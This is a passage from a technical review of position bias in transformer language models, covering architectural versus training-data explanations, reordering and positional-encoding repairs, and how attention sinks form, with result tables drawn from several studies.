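Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, raise this point against Chowdhury's model and prove a general version, in which the share from attention can differ from layer to layer. Later tokens keep some influence if the shares add up to a finite total however many layers there are, but the first token ends up with all the influence if the total grows without limit. A residual connection alone therefore doesn't guarantee a U-shaped position bias.

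Chowdhury also overstates how little influence the middle has. The paper describes a "factorial dead zone" there, with influence of order $1/(H-1)!$ in a network of $H$ layers, but that factor comes from the formula without residual connections. With residual connections, some information passes from the middle to the end in a single attention step, and this contribution does not shrink factorially. In Chowdhury's own measurements on an untrained 24-layer network, the highest influence was only about 100 times the lowest, whereas $23!$ is about $2.6 \times 10^{22}$.

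### Influence before and after training

That network was Qwen2-0.5B with random weights, given inputs of 2,048 tokens. For each position, Chowdhury measured the size of a gradient, or how fast the sum of the model's output scores changes as that token's embedding changes. The formula and the measurements ranked the positions almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The curves with and without RoPE also had a rank correlation of 0.99 with each other. Untrained versions of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, which encode position differently, also had U-shaped curves.

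Chowdhury then ran the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B on 200 inputs from the collection of Google questions that Liu and colleagues had used. The broad U remained and had become deeper, with the highest influence about 1,000 times the lowest. Training had also added features that the formula lacks. High influence had spread back from the final token over the last 10 to 15% of the input, and sharp spikes appeared where Chowdhury had joined excerpts from different documents, even though nothing marked the joins.

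Chowdhury concludes from this that standard training does not overcome the bias. The evidence is thin for such a general claim, because the detailed comparison uses one model with half a billion parameters and the only further checks are on the two GPT-2 models.

Herasimchyk and colleagues studied larger models, with up to 176 billion parameters. They calculated each layer's share from the sizes of the vectors that attention added and that the residual connection carried forward, instead of choosing a value for $a$. They then compared predicted and measured influence curves for ten models on three collections of text. Their error score is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one curve into the other, as a fraction of the input's length. It was 0.62 for the theory without residual connections, 0.60 with an equal mix of attention and residual in every layer, and 0.09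 with the calculated shares.

They also tested the theory by multiplying the output of every attention layer in six models by 0.8 or 1.2, leaving the residual path unchanged. The theory correctly predicted whether the influence of the first 26 and last 26 positions would rise or fall in all 24 comparisons, although four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. This experiment is better evidence than the close fit between the two curves that the balance between attention and the residual path controls influence, because the curves could have similar shapes by coincidence.

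These results refine the explanation that the mask causes position bias. The mask pulls influence towards the start, while residual connections and position encodings pull it towards the end. But these three effects do not guarantee a U-shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues constructed a three-token example that meets their assumptions and gives the middle token 84% of the influence.

It is also unclear how much of this counts as architecture. Chowdhury objects that shares taken from trained models include the effects of training, so they cannot separate design from learning. The objection is stronger for models with RoPE. Removing the content of their queries and keys would also remove RoPE's rotation, so Herasimchyk and colleagues had to use attention patterns from the trained models. For the ALiBi models, they could leave out content and use only the mask and the fixed distance penalty. On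 texts of 256 tokens, their predictions were about as accurate for the ALiBi models as for the RoPE models, which suggests that learned content matters little to the average curve in short texts. At 2,048 tokens, the errors were 0.07 to 0.16 for the ALiBi models and 0.04 to 0.12 for the RoPE models. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute the ALiBi models' looser fit to leaving out content.

### From influence to wrong answers

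A U-shaped influence curve would explain lost in the middle only if low influence led to wrong answers. Chowdhury does not equate low influence with wrong answers, and writes at the start of the paper that "we do not claim that this bias is insurmountable". In the conclusion, however, Chowdhury calls lost in the middle a "structural inevitability" of deep transformers. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to retrieval failures for future work. Neither paper runs the obvious test, which is to compare influence with accuracy at the same positions in the same model.

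There are reasons to expect the two to differ. Chowdhury's measure does not distinguish a change that favours the right answer from one that favours a wrong answer. Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged influence over ordinary text, where the next word often depends on the last few, so good prediction may require high influence near the end.

The rise at the end of Chowdhury's curve is also in the wrong place. In the formula, influence falls steadily from the first token to the second-last, then jumps at the final one. But in the document tests the question comes after the documents, so the final token is not part of any document. The formula therefore gives the last document the least influence, although many models use that document well. In the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B, the wider region of high influence near the end could cover a last document, but that region appeared only with training.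 The U that exists before training therefore differs from the U that Liu and colleagues found in accuracy.

Large models pose a further problem for the architectural explanation. Qwen3-235B has a causal mask and residual connections, yet its best and worst positions differed by only 2.3 points on English documents in the October 2026 comparison. Larger models generally have more layers, which should strengthen the bias towards the start, according to Wu and colleagues. Perhaps a well-trained model learns to attend to relevant text wherever it appears, which would reduce the bias. Chowdhury's account allows for this because its formula leaves out attention that depends on content. But then the influence curve can't predict how much accuracy a trained model will lose when the relevant text is in the middle. Whether the mask and residual connections explain wrong answers remains contested.

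### What repairs reveal

Repairs link a suspected cause to accuracy more directly, because they change the cause and count the right answers. The simplest repairs reorder the documents without changing the model. Yi and colleagues gave models two relevant documents and one irrelevant one in all six possible orders. Accuracy was higher in the orders that gave the relevant documents the most attention. This fits the attention explanation but doesn't isolate attention as the cause, since changing the order also changes everything else that depends on position.

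Their repair, AttnRank, measures how much attention a model gives each position and puts the most relevant documents in the favoured places. Yi and colleagues published it at the ACL conference in July 2026 and report substantial improvements across ten models. The question-answering scores for six of them are more modest:

| Model | Random order | Best simple ordering | AttnRank |
|---|---|---|---|
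| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 41.41 | 42.92 | 41.56 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.47 | 41.52 | 42.17 |
| Llama-2-13B | 38.37 | 40.74 | 41.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.36 | 43.19 | 43.09 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 44.77 | 45.04 | 46.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.45 | 39.82 | 41.77 |

The simple orderings put the most relevant documents first, last or at both ends. AttnRank beat the best of them by 0.3 to 2 points in four models and lost to it in the other two. Measuring a model's attention is therefore only slightly more useful than trying a few fixed orders.

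An older method, attention sorting, moves the documents that receive the most attention to the end of the prompt, then measures attention again and repeats. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, asked why it needs several rounds. Their hypothesis was that position bias distorts the first measurement. If so, subtracting or dividing out the bias should make one round as good as five. An automated research system designed and ran the experiments, using about 166 documents per prompt and two models:

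| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One round | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One round, bias corrected | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five rounds | 95.5% | 70.7% |

For the LLaMA model, one round of sorting was already nearly as good as five, so there was almost nothing to correct. The YaRN model strongly favours recent text, but the correction closed only 37% of its gap between one round and five. The system chose the correction's settings on the same questions it used for the final scores, which would normally inflate those scores, so the shortfall is more convincing. The shortfall may come from a poor estimate of the bias, because the system inferred it from the other documents in the prompt instead of using a dummy document as Hsieh and colleagues did. If the estimate was sound, attention is not a simple combination of relevance and position,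 and repeated sorting helps in some way that the hypothesis leaves out.

The most informative repair concerns RoPE. Zehle and Aßenmacher (2026), in *Can Calibration of Positional Encodings Enhance Long Context Utilization?*, changed the position numbers that RoPE receives, without retraining. Their most successful method, Moses, inserts a gap of 10,000 in the numbering halfway through the passages, so that no passage has a number in the middle of the range. They placed the answer at five points among 100 passages, about 16,000 tokens in all:

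| Model | First | 20% | Middle | 80% | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unaltered | 27.5% | 31.5% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with gap | 50.1% | 50.7% | 50.9% | 50.1% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, unaltered | 56.9% | 50.9% | 53.1% | 51.9% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, with gap | 54.4% | 51.4% | 51.9% | 52.3% | 55.1% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap nearly removed the position bias, so position encoding clearly contributes to the bias. But the result is hard to reconcile with decay. The question comes after all the passages, so the gap puts the first fifty passages 10,000 positions further from it. Accuracy still rose by 22.6 points when the answer was in the first passage, though it should have fallen if distance made the model miss early passages. Zhang and colleagues' 2024 repair also worked by shortening distances in Vicuna-7B, whereas the gap lengthens them. Accuracy rose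 when the answer came last too, so the gap evidently improves something besides the balance between positions.

The benefits depended on the task as well as the model. On questions that required two facts scattered through 8,000 tokens of irrelevant text, the gap raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 25.3% to 38.3% and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 12.5% to 10.8%. On the passage test, only Llama of the two had benefited.

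The unaltered Llama-3.1-8B did steadily better as the answer moved towards the end, while the unaltered Qwen2.5-14B did best when the answer was at either end. Both models have a causal mask, residual connections and RoPE, so those three parts alone do not determine the shape of the curve. The difference must come from the models' size, finer details of their design, or their training.

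## Position bias blamed on the training data

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B were also trained on different text, and the rival explanation of position bias starts from that difference. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. If the useful information in the training examples is usually in certain positions, the model can reduce its errors by favouring those positions, and it will keep favouring them when the information is elsewhere.

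*Look at the First Sentence* (2020) found this effect in BERT, an early language model that answers a question by marking the answer in a passage. When the answers in the training passages were heavily concentrated in one position, BERT learned to mark that position and scored only 37.48%. The researchers then trained BERT alongside a second predictor based only on how often answers appeared in each position. BERT no longer had to learn those frequencies itself, and its score rose to 81.64%.

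*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) applied the same idea to a text generator. The researchers hypothesized that long training texts give too little sign that any position can hold crucial information. They trained Mistral-7B on questions about segments of about 128 tokens within contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the resulting model lost much less information in the middle. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found a similar improvement in a larger model, Hunyuan-A13B. Early in its training on long texts, the model gave correct answers an especially low probability when the relevant text was 30% to 80% of the way through the input, but this gap shrank as training went on.

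Neither result shows what originally caused the bias, because training can remove a bias even if training did not cause it. A better test would change only the training data and check whether the bias appears.

### Word lists that produce a U-shape

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, borrowed two tasks from research on human memory. People who hear a list of words also tend to remember the beginning and end best. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2 1B from random weights on 100,000 lists of 64 random nouns. In free recall, the model had to reproduce the whole list in any order. In running span, it had to reproduce only the last few words, with the number chosen at random from one to seven. A third task combined the two, so the model had to give the last few words and then the whole list.

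| Training task | GPT-2 Small and Large | Llama-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | Nearly perfect; recall starts at the beginning | Nearly perfect; recall starts at the beginning |
| Running span | Better on words nearer the end | Better on words nearer the end |
| Both | U-shaped accuracy | Nearly perfect; recall starts at either end |

The recency effect follows directly from the task. The last word was part of the answer in every running-span trial, but the seventh-last was part of it in only one trial in seven. In the combined task, a word $k$ places from the end was needed on average

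$$D(k) = 1 + \frac{\max(0,\, 8-k)}{7}$$

times per trial. That is twice for the last word, 1.14 times for the seventh-last and once for every word before it.

The formula gives no advantage to the start of the list, and the training answers gave none either, because the team shuffled the words in them. The models still began their free recall with the first words, and the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled those words better than the ones in the middle. Something other than the distribution of useful positions must have produced the early half of the U-shaped curve.

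Salvatore and colleagues attribute better recall of the beginning of a list to causal processing, in which a model reads from left to right without looking ahead. They trained two further models on free recall. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one word at a time, recalled the beginning best. T5, a transformer whose encoder reads the whole list in both directions, recalled all positions equally well and was equally likely to start its recall at any of them. This fits their explanation, but the two networks differ in much more than the direction of reading.

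They also tested attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first, that draw a large share of attention regardless of their content. They disrupted the attention layers in which the first token received more than 80% of the attention on average. Free recall got worse, most of all for the first word, and the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks lost their U-shape. Running span did not change significantly. This alone is weak evidence about sinks, because disrupting whole layers also removes their other functions. A more precise test on GPT-2 Small gave stronger evidence. Disrupting attention to the first token harmed recall of the whole list, whereas doing the same at another position usually harmed recall only around that position.

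The combined task could exaggerate the recency effect, because the model writes out the last few words just before it starts on the whole list, which may make them easier to repeat. But the U-shape also appeared in a second set of experiments, where the models filled in missing symbols in a sequence and this objection applies less. It was again pronounced in the GPT-2 models and much smaller in Llama.

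Salvatore and colleagues describe the U-shape as an optimal adaptation to the two tasks. Llama-3.2 1B's results count against "optimal", since it was trained on the same lists and showed almost no drop in the middle. The U-shape is better described as a suboptimal solution that the weaker models learned. Llama is larger than both GPT-2 models and also encodes position differently, so the experiment does not show whether its size or its design made the difference.

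### Eight search models and four sets of data

The clearest test of the data explanation uses dense retrievers, which are search models that turn queries and documents into vectors and rank each document by how closely its vector matches the query's. Many retrievers do worse when the relevant passage comes late in a document. Some of these are built on encoders such as BERT, which have no causal mask, so the mask cannot be the only cause of the bias.

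Yu and colleagues built their training data in four steps:

1. They divided Wikipedia articles of 256 to 8,192 characters into three equal parts.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote queries meant to be answerable from only one of the parts.
3. Three other ranking models scored every part against the query. The team kept a query only if all three preferred the intended part by a clear margin, which left 481,236 of about 2.9 million.
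4. From these they drew four training sets of about 41,000 examples, with the same mix of document lengths. The answers were all at the start, all in the middle, all at the end, or evenly spread.

They fine-tuned eight models on each set, which made 32 runs. Within each model, only the position of the answers differed between runs. To measure the effect, they scored how near the top of the results the right document came, separately for answers at different places in the document. Their sensitivity index is

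$$\text{PSI} = 1 - \frac{\text{lowest score}}{\text{highest score}},$$

so 0 means that position makes no difference. On a test with short passages, the index for each run was:

| Model | Causal mask | Trained on start | Middle | End | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | No | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 |
| Longformer-base | No | 0.304 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| ModernBERT-base | No | 0.433 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.088 |
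| ModernBERT-large | No | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.082 |
| GPT-2-medium | Yes | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| BLOOM-560M | Yes | 0.536 | 0.290 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| TinyLlama-NoPE | Yes | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 |

In all eight models, the direction of the bias followed the training data. When the answer was in the first 100 characters, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training on starts and 0.415 after training on ends. When the answer came after the first 500 characters, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702, respectively.

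Evenly spread data gave the lowest sensitivity every time. Yu and colleagues report reductions of 56% to 87% across three tests, measured against the most sensitive of the three skewed runs for each model. Against the least sensitive skewed run, the reductions in the table are 39% to 76%. Neither range measures the improvement over a retriever trained on ordinary data. Accuracy suffered little, as the even spread produced the best average score for five of the eight models and came within 0.007 of the best for the other three.

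Queries about the end of an article might differ in content from queries about its start, so the team also moved the same passage to different places in the same document. In the two models they tested this way, position explained 67% to 98% of the variation in average scores after skewed training, and at most 2% after even training. The preference also appeared in documents in six languages that were not in the fine-tuning data, so it did not depend on English wording.

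Another control shows that skewed training data can produce a position bias only if the architecture gives the model some information about position. The team removed BERT's position encoding and repeated the training with relevant passages at the start of documents, at the end, and spread evenly. BERT has no causal mask, so this left it almost no way to tell where a passage was. It still found documents, but the skewed data no longer made it prefer either end.

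The retrievers already had a position bias before this training. Removing the last third of a document changed Qwen3-0.6B's vector for it by 0.102 on average, while removing the first third changed it by 0.014. Training on about 41,000 examples focused on document starts reversed this bias, changing the figures to 0.029 and 0.257. Other models kept part of their original bias. After the same kind of training, GPT-2-medium ranked documents with early answers higher, but when the team moved a relevant passage through ten positions in a document, the document still matched the query most closely with the passage in last place.

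This experiment is more useful as an example of how to test explanations of the lost-in-the-middle effect than as direct evidence about it. The eight models are retrievers, which produce vectors rather than text, and the largest has 1.1 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models, so they showed that data can redirect a bias, but not how the bias arose during the original training.

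### Similar designs with different biases

If the architecture determined the direction of the bias, text generators with similar architectures should favour the same positions. In *Lost at the End*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three models that answer questions about images, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They placed the relevant passage first, in the middle or last among ten passages. On two sets of questions, all three models did best when the relevant passage came first, scoring 16 to 26 percentage points higher than when it came last. On one set, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was 45.2% with the passage first, 32.3% with it in the middle and 28.6% with it last.

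The images did not cause this preference, since the gap was at least as large without them in all three combinations of model and question set that the team checked. Relevance did not cause it either. In one test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the least relevant wrong passage came first, the most relevant wrong passage ninth, and the correct passage last. The model took its answer from the first passage 73 times and from the ninth 7 times.

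The three models also favoured the first document over the last by 5 to 7 points on text-only questions from the 2023 lost-in-the-middle test. Llama-2 7B had shown only a recency bias on that test. All four are causal transformers with residual connections and some form of RoPE, so Liu, Gu and colleagues conclude that the direction of the bias depends on the model family. The contrast with Llama-2 is somewhat uncertain because Llama-2 favoured the end in one set-up and the beginning in another.

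Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, and they also show differences between models. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) measured how much each earlier token mattered to the next-word predictions of four models. The opening tokens accounted for more than a quarter of the total importance in the early layers of Llama-3, but for consistently little in Phi-2. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) found that position bias in five-passage prompts depended mainly on the model, with some variation between languages.

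Differences in position bias between languages are hard to explain by architecture alone, because a model has the same architecture in every language. In multiple-choice tests by Li and colleagues, moving the correct option changed Qwen3-30B's accuracy by up to 3.4 points in English and 27.5 in Japanese. The tests measured bias among answer options rather than documents, but they show how much a bias can vary while the weights and architecture stay the same.

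None of this proves that the training data made the difference, because model families also differ in size, depth and design details. Liu, Gu and colleagues name instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, as a possible source but did not test it. It is unlikely to be the only source, since the 2023 study found a U-shape in MPT-30B both before and after instruction tuning.

### Similar data with different designs

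The opposite comparison keeps the training text the same and changes the architecture. Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026), in *Mixing Matters*, compared a transformer with two state-space models of about the same size, all trained on a large text collection called the Pile. A state-space model has no attention. It reads one token at a time and carries a summary of fixed size forward. With ten documents and 800 questions, the advantages over the middle position were:

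| Model | Answer first | Answer last |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B (transformer) | +5.2 points | +7.5 points |
| Mamba-2.8B (state-space) | −0.1 | +7.7 |
| Mamba2-2.7B (state-space) | −1.8 | +10.5 |

Only the transformer favoured the start, so the architecture evidently matters when the text is the same. The models also differ in depth and position encoding, so the result does not isolate attention as the cause. A closer comparison used two 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same data, one with a few added attention layers. The added layers raised the advantage of the first position by 1.9 points, but the margin of error ran from −0.6 to 4.4.

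This result also shows that causal processing, or reading from left to right, does not by itself produce a preference for the start. State-space models read in this direction, as the recurrent network of Salvatore and colleagues did, yet they showed no primacy effect. The recurrent network had learned from a task that required the whole list. Left-to-right reading may produce the preference only when the training task requires information from far back.

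Behera and colleagues also compared two versions of the Mamba model trained on different text collections and detected no difference in the shape of the curve. This comparison hardly tests the data explanation, because both collections are broad mixtures of ordinary text, and useful information may appear in much the same places in each. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. When the question was repeated before and after the documents, a state-space model that had shown no advantage for the first position gained one of 10.3 points.

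### How architecture and data combine

The two explanations conflict only in their extreme forms. The small networks of Wu and colleagues show how both can be partly right. They produced a U-shape only when the training answers came from both ends. When the answers were always in one place, the networks with a position encoding learned to favour that place, whether it was the first, the middle or the last. Those with only a causal mask could learn to favour only the start, and the deeper networks favoured the start even without any skew in the data.

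The architecture therefore gives a model an initial position bias and limits which biases it can learn. Within those limits, training can strengthen, weaken or reverse the initial bias. This is compatible with the U-shaped influence that Chowdhury derived for untrained networks.

Several teams, using different architectures and tasks, have confirmed that training data can set the direction of a position bias in small models. The GPT-2 models favoured the start of lists even when their training tasks did not, which refutes the claim that data alone determine the bias. Researchers still dispute whether training data explain the dip in large text generators.

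Nobody has established where useful information appears in the long texts that large models learn from, so the case for blaming the training data lacks a basic measurement. News articles put the main facts first, and the next word in a sentence usually depends most on the few words before it. These patterns could lead models to favor the beginning and end of a text, but Wu and colleagues describe the positional structure of natural language as unclear. Researchers could measure it by deleting one section of a long text at a time and recording how much worse a model predicts what follows.

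The deciding experiment would vary architecture and data together in text generators with several billion parameters, trained from scratch. Behera and colleagues propose the architecture part, training transformers, state-space models and hybrids on the same data with the same treatment of position. The data part would come from the retriever study. Each long training text would consist of separate passages followed by a continuation that depends on one of them. The researchers could put that passage at the start, in the middle or at the end, or distribute its placement evenly across all positions, without changing its wording.

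The researchers would train every architecture on every version of the data, from several random starting points. At intervals during training, they would measure the influence of each position and the accuracy of answers that depend on it. These measurements would also test whether influence is linked to accuracy, which the architectural studies left open.

Two of the data sets would be especially informative. In one, useful information is spread evenly across positions, so any dip that remained in the middle would measure the architecture's contribution. In the other, the useful passage is always in the middle, so the models should do best there if the data dominate, but still do best at the ends if the architecture dominates. The speed of learning would also matter, because a model might eventually learn to favour the middle but need many more examples than it needs to favour the start.

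Architecture and training data may not each account for a fixed share of position bias. In Wu and colleagues' networks, the effect of data that favoured the last position depended on whether the network had a position encoding. When two factors interact like this, their shares can be stated only for a particular combination of architecture and data.

Training dozens of large text generators would be expensive, whereas all 32 retriever runs together took only about 48 GPU-hours. A cheaper experiment could fine-tune one existing large model on each of the four kinds of data and compare the results with the original. This would show how easily data can change the model's position bias, but not where the original bias came from.

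## How attention sinks form

Attention sinks, which helped GPT-2 Small recall word lists, are very common in language models. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found strong sinks in about 80% of the attention heads of Llama 3.1 405B (*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*). The sink is often just a start-of-text marker, which carries no information about the text itself. Researchers have tried to explain what sinks do for a model and which internal parts produce them.

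### The discovery

Xiao, Tian and colleagues came across attention sinks while trying to make a chatbot run indefinitely (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, 2023). A transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the text. An obvious way to limit this is to keep only the most recent ones. They tried this with Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book, using a cache that held 1,024 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

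| Tokens kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The 1,024 most recent | 5,158.07 |
| The first four and the 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first four, and the 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

The model broke down without its first few tokens, but it worked nearly as well when four line breaks replaced the original words, so the tokens' position mattered far more than their content. Barbero and colleagues note that researchers had described similar patterns in smaller models in 2019, under names such as "null attention".

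Xiao and colleagues blamed the softmax. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Suppose five tokens all have the same score. Each gets a weight of 0.2, and the head outputs the average of their values whether or not that average is useful. Now add a sink whose score is higher by 5. Its weight is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+5} \approx 0.97,$$

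and the other five share the remaining 0.03. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head outputs almost nothing, which makes the sink a kind of off switch.

Deleting the sink causes the breakdown because it raises each of the other five weights from 0.0065 to 0.2, about thirtyfold, so a head that had added almost nothing now adds a large vector to every position. Xiao and colleagues argued that the first token is a convenient place for a sink because every later position can attend to it.

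### Testing the softmax explanation

If the sum-to-one rule causes sinks, relaxing it should remove them. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with an extra 1 in the softmax's denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than one. The model still relied on its initial tokens. Another model, trained with a learnable placeholder at the start of every text, relied only on that placeholder.

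The extra 1 probably failed because it acts like an empty token whose score is always zero, so a head can use it only by pushing all the other scores well below zero. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried a more flexible version. They added a slot with a value vector of zero and let each head learn the slot's key. They called a token a sink in a head if it received more than 0.3 of the attention on average. The extra slot became a sink in 73% of heads, and the first token was not a sink in any. When they gave the slot a large value vector instead, it was a sink in only 1.5% of heads, and the first token was again a sink in 26%. The off-switch explanation predicts this, since a slot with a large value vector can't turn a head off.

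Gu and colleagues also replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight independently of the others. Only 0.4% of heads in small models then had a sink. When they normalised the sigmoid weights to sum to one, the share rose to 30%. The two models differ only in normalisation, so this is good evidence that normalisation contributes to sinks. In a model with one billion parameters, replacing the softmax with the unnormalised sigmoid cut the share from 45.1% to 2.5%, but predictions were slightly worse.

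### When sinks appear in training

Models learn attention sinks during training. In a small Llama-style model that Gu and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three larger models and found the first sinks after 0.3% to 2.1% of training. In these models, sinks started in the middle layers rather than spreading up from the lowest. In Pythia 1B, they appeared in layers 6 to 8 and 10 to 14 at the same checkpoint.

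The training data influence where the sink forms. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink moved to the second token. When they put the same token in the second or third position of every text, the sink moved to that token.

Position encoding does not determine whether sinks form. Gu and colleagues trained models with five kinds of encoding and one without any, and all six had sinks, which refutes the claim that RoPE creates them. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) adds evidence from already trained models, reporting that moving the opening marker to the sixteenth position in Llama-3.2-3B produced a sink there as well.

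### How the first token comes to stand out

Repeated tokens provide a clue to what sets the first token apart. In Llama and Mistral models, the sink at the first position disappears when the text is a single token repeated. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* reports that inserting one different token restores the sink in 68% to 80% of heads in Llama-2-7B.

The causal mask makes the first token different from the rest. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention never mixes its value with anything else, while each later token receives an average over its own value and those of earlier tokens. If all the tokens are identical, averaging changes nothing and the difference disappears.

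In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the difference in terms of variance. The average of $n$ independent values, each with variance $\sigma^2$, has variance $\sigma^2/n$. A token that attends equally to ten unrelated tokens therefore receives a vector with one tenth the variance of the first token's. They measured a sharp drop in variance across positions in the first layers of Llama-2-7B.

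Sinks also coincide with massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of a token's vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how these lead to sinks in Llama and Qwen models. Together, the two studies describe this sequence:

1. Attention leaves the first token unmixed. Whatever the token is, its vector goes through the same fixed transformation, which turns it towards a particular direction.
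2. An early feed-forward step amplifies vectors in that direction. The output grows with the square of the match, so a vector that matches twice as well produces an output four times as large. The amplified signal goes into only a few coordinates.
3. The residual connection carries these massive activations through the middle layers.
4. Before each attention operation, the model normalises the vector to a standard length. This shrinks every coordinate except the huge ones.
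5. The first token's key therefore comes out nearly the same in every prompt, and many heads have learned queries that match it.

A small example shows the fourth step. Normalisation divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of coordinates. The vector (1000, 2, −3, 1) becomes about (2, 0.004, −0.006, 0.002), and (1000, −4, 1, 5) becomes about (2, −0.008, 0.002, 0.01). The vectors for two different tokens are now almost identical, so a head can learn one query that matches either of them. In Llama-2-7B, Li, Jiang and colleagues found one coordinate that was 263 times the average after normalisation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whole vocabularies in seven models, and more than 98% of tokens produced massive activations when they came first.

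Two interventions support the beginning of this causal sequence. When Li, Jiang and colleagues blocked a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it, the token became a sink. It also became a sink when they left the mask unchanged and amplified the difference between the token's attention output and the average output. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not have this effect, so a larger vector alone isn't enough. Both experiments used trained models, so they show what triggers sinks in Llama-2-7B but not why the mechanism develops during training.

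### Massive activations are one route among several

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the later steps by retraining. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or the training at a time:

| Change | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
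| A bounded function in place of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Attention layers in place of feed-forward layers | 73.9% | 637 | 10.8 |
| Training only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

In the second and third rows, the activations shrank by a factor of 7 to 25 while the sinks remained, which refutes the claim that sinks require massive activations. The last row shows that massive activations are not sufficient to produce sinks in most heads, since most of the sinks disappeared even though the activations were ten times larger than usual. A narrower claim survives, that sinks usually form through massive activations in models with the standard arrangement of normalisation.

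Even in those models, the sudden jump in activations that supposedly causes the sink does not always come first. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) recorded the layer at which the sink appeared for each of 50 prompts in Qwen3. It appeared at layer 7 for forty prompts and at layer 3 for the other ten, but the jump came at layer 6 in both groups, so for ten prompts it came after the sink.

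Yang and Song found a broader change in how the variation among the tokens' vectors was spread over different directions, two to three layers before a sink formed. They edited this spread without changing the attention that the layer had already computed. The edit slightly weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS, so the spread can't control sinks in the same way in all models.

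### The circuit in GPT-2

The most detailed account of an attention sink is *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026). It covers the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a small and old model. Unlike Llama models, GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and each of its attention heads adds a learned constant, the query bias, to every query.

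The query bias makes a sink possible because it is the same wherever the query comes from. If $q_i$ is the part of the query that depends on the token and $b$ is the bias, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is proportional to

$$(q_i + b)\cdot k_j = q_i\cdot k_j + b\cdot k_j.$$

The second term doesn't depend on $i$, so if the first token's key points in the direction of the query bias $b$, every position gives the first token a higher score. In GPT-2, the first layer's feed-forward step turns the encoding of position 1 into massive activations at three coordinates. The key weights then map those coordinates onto the direction of $b$.

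Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the circuit on 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, split equally among ordinary language, maths problems and computer code. They measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each input to the first position.

| Intervention | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Replace the first position's encoding with the second's | 0.017 |
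| Swap the processed encodings of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Remove all position encodings | 0.099 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Skip every feed-forward step | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights for the three coordinates | 0.367 |
| *Control:* zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |
| *Control:* blank out the first token's embedding | 0.561 |
| *Control:* swap the unprocessed encodings after the feed-forward step | 0.557 |

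The controls make this explanation convincing. Zeroing three random coordinates had no effect, so the drop to 0.367 was not caused by general damage to the keys. Blanking out the first token shows that its identity does not matter. The two swaps show that later layers rely on the encoding only after the feed-forward step has transformed it.

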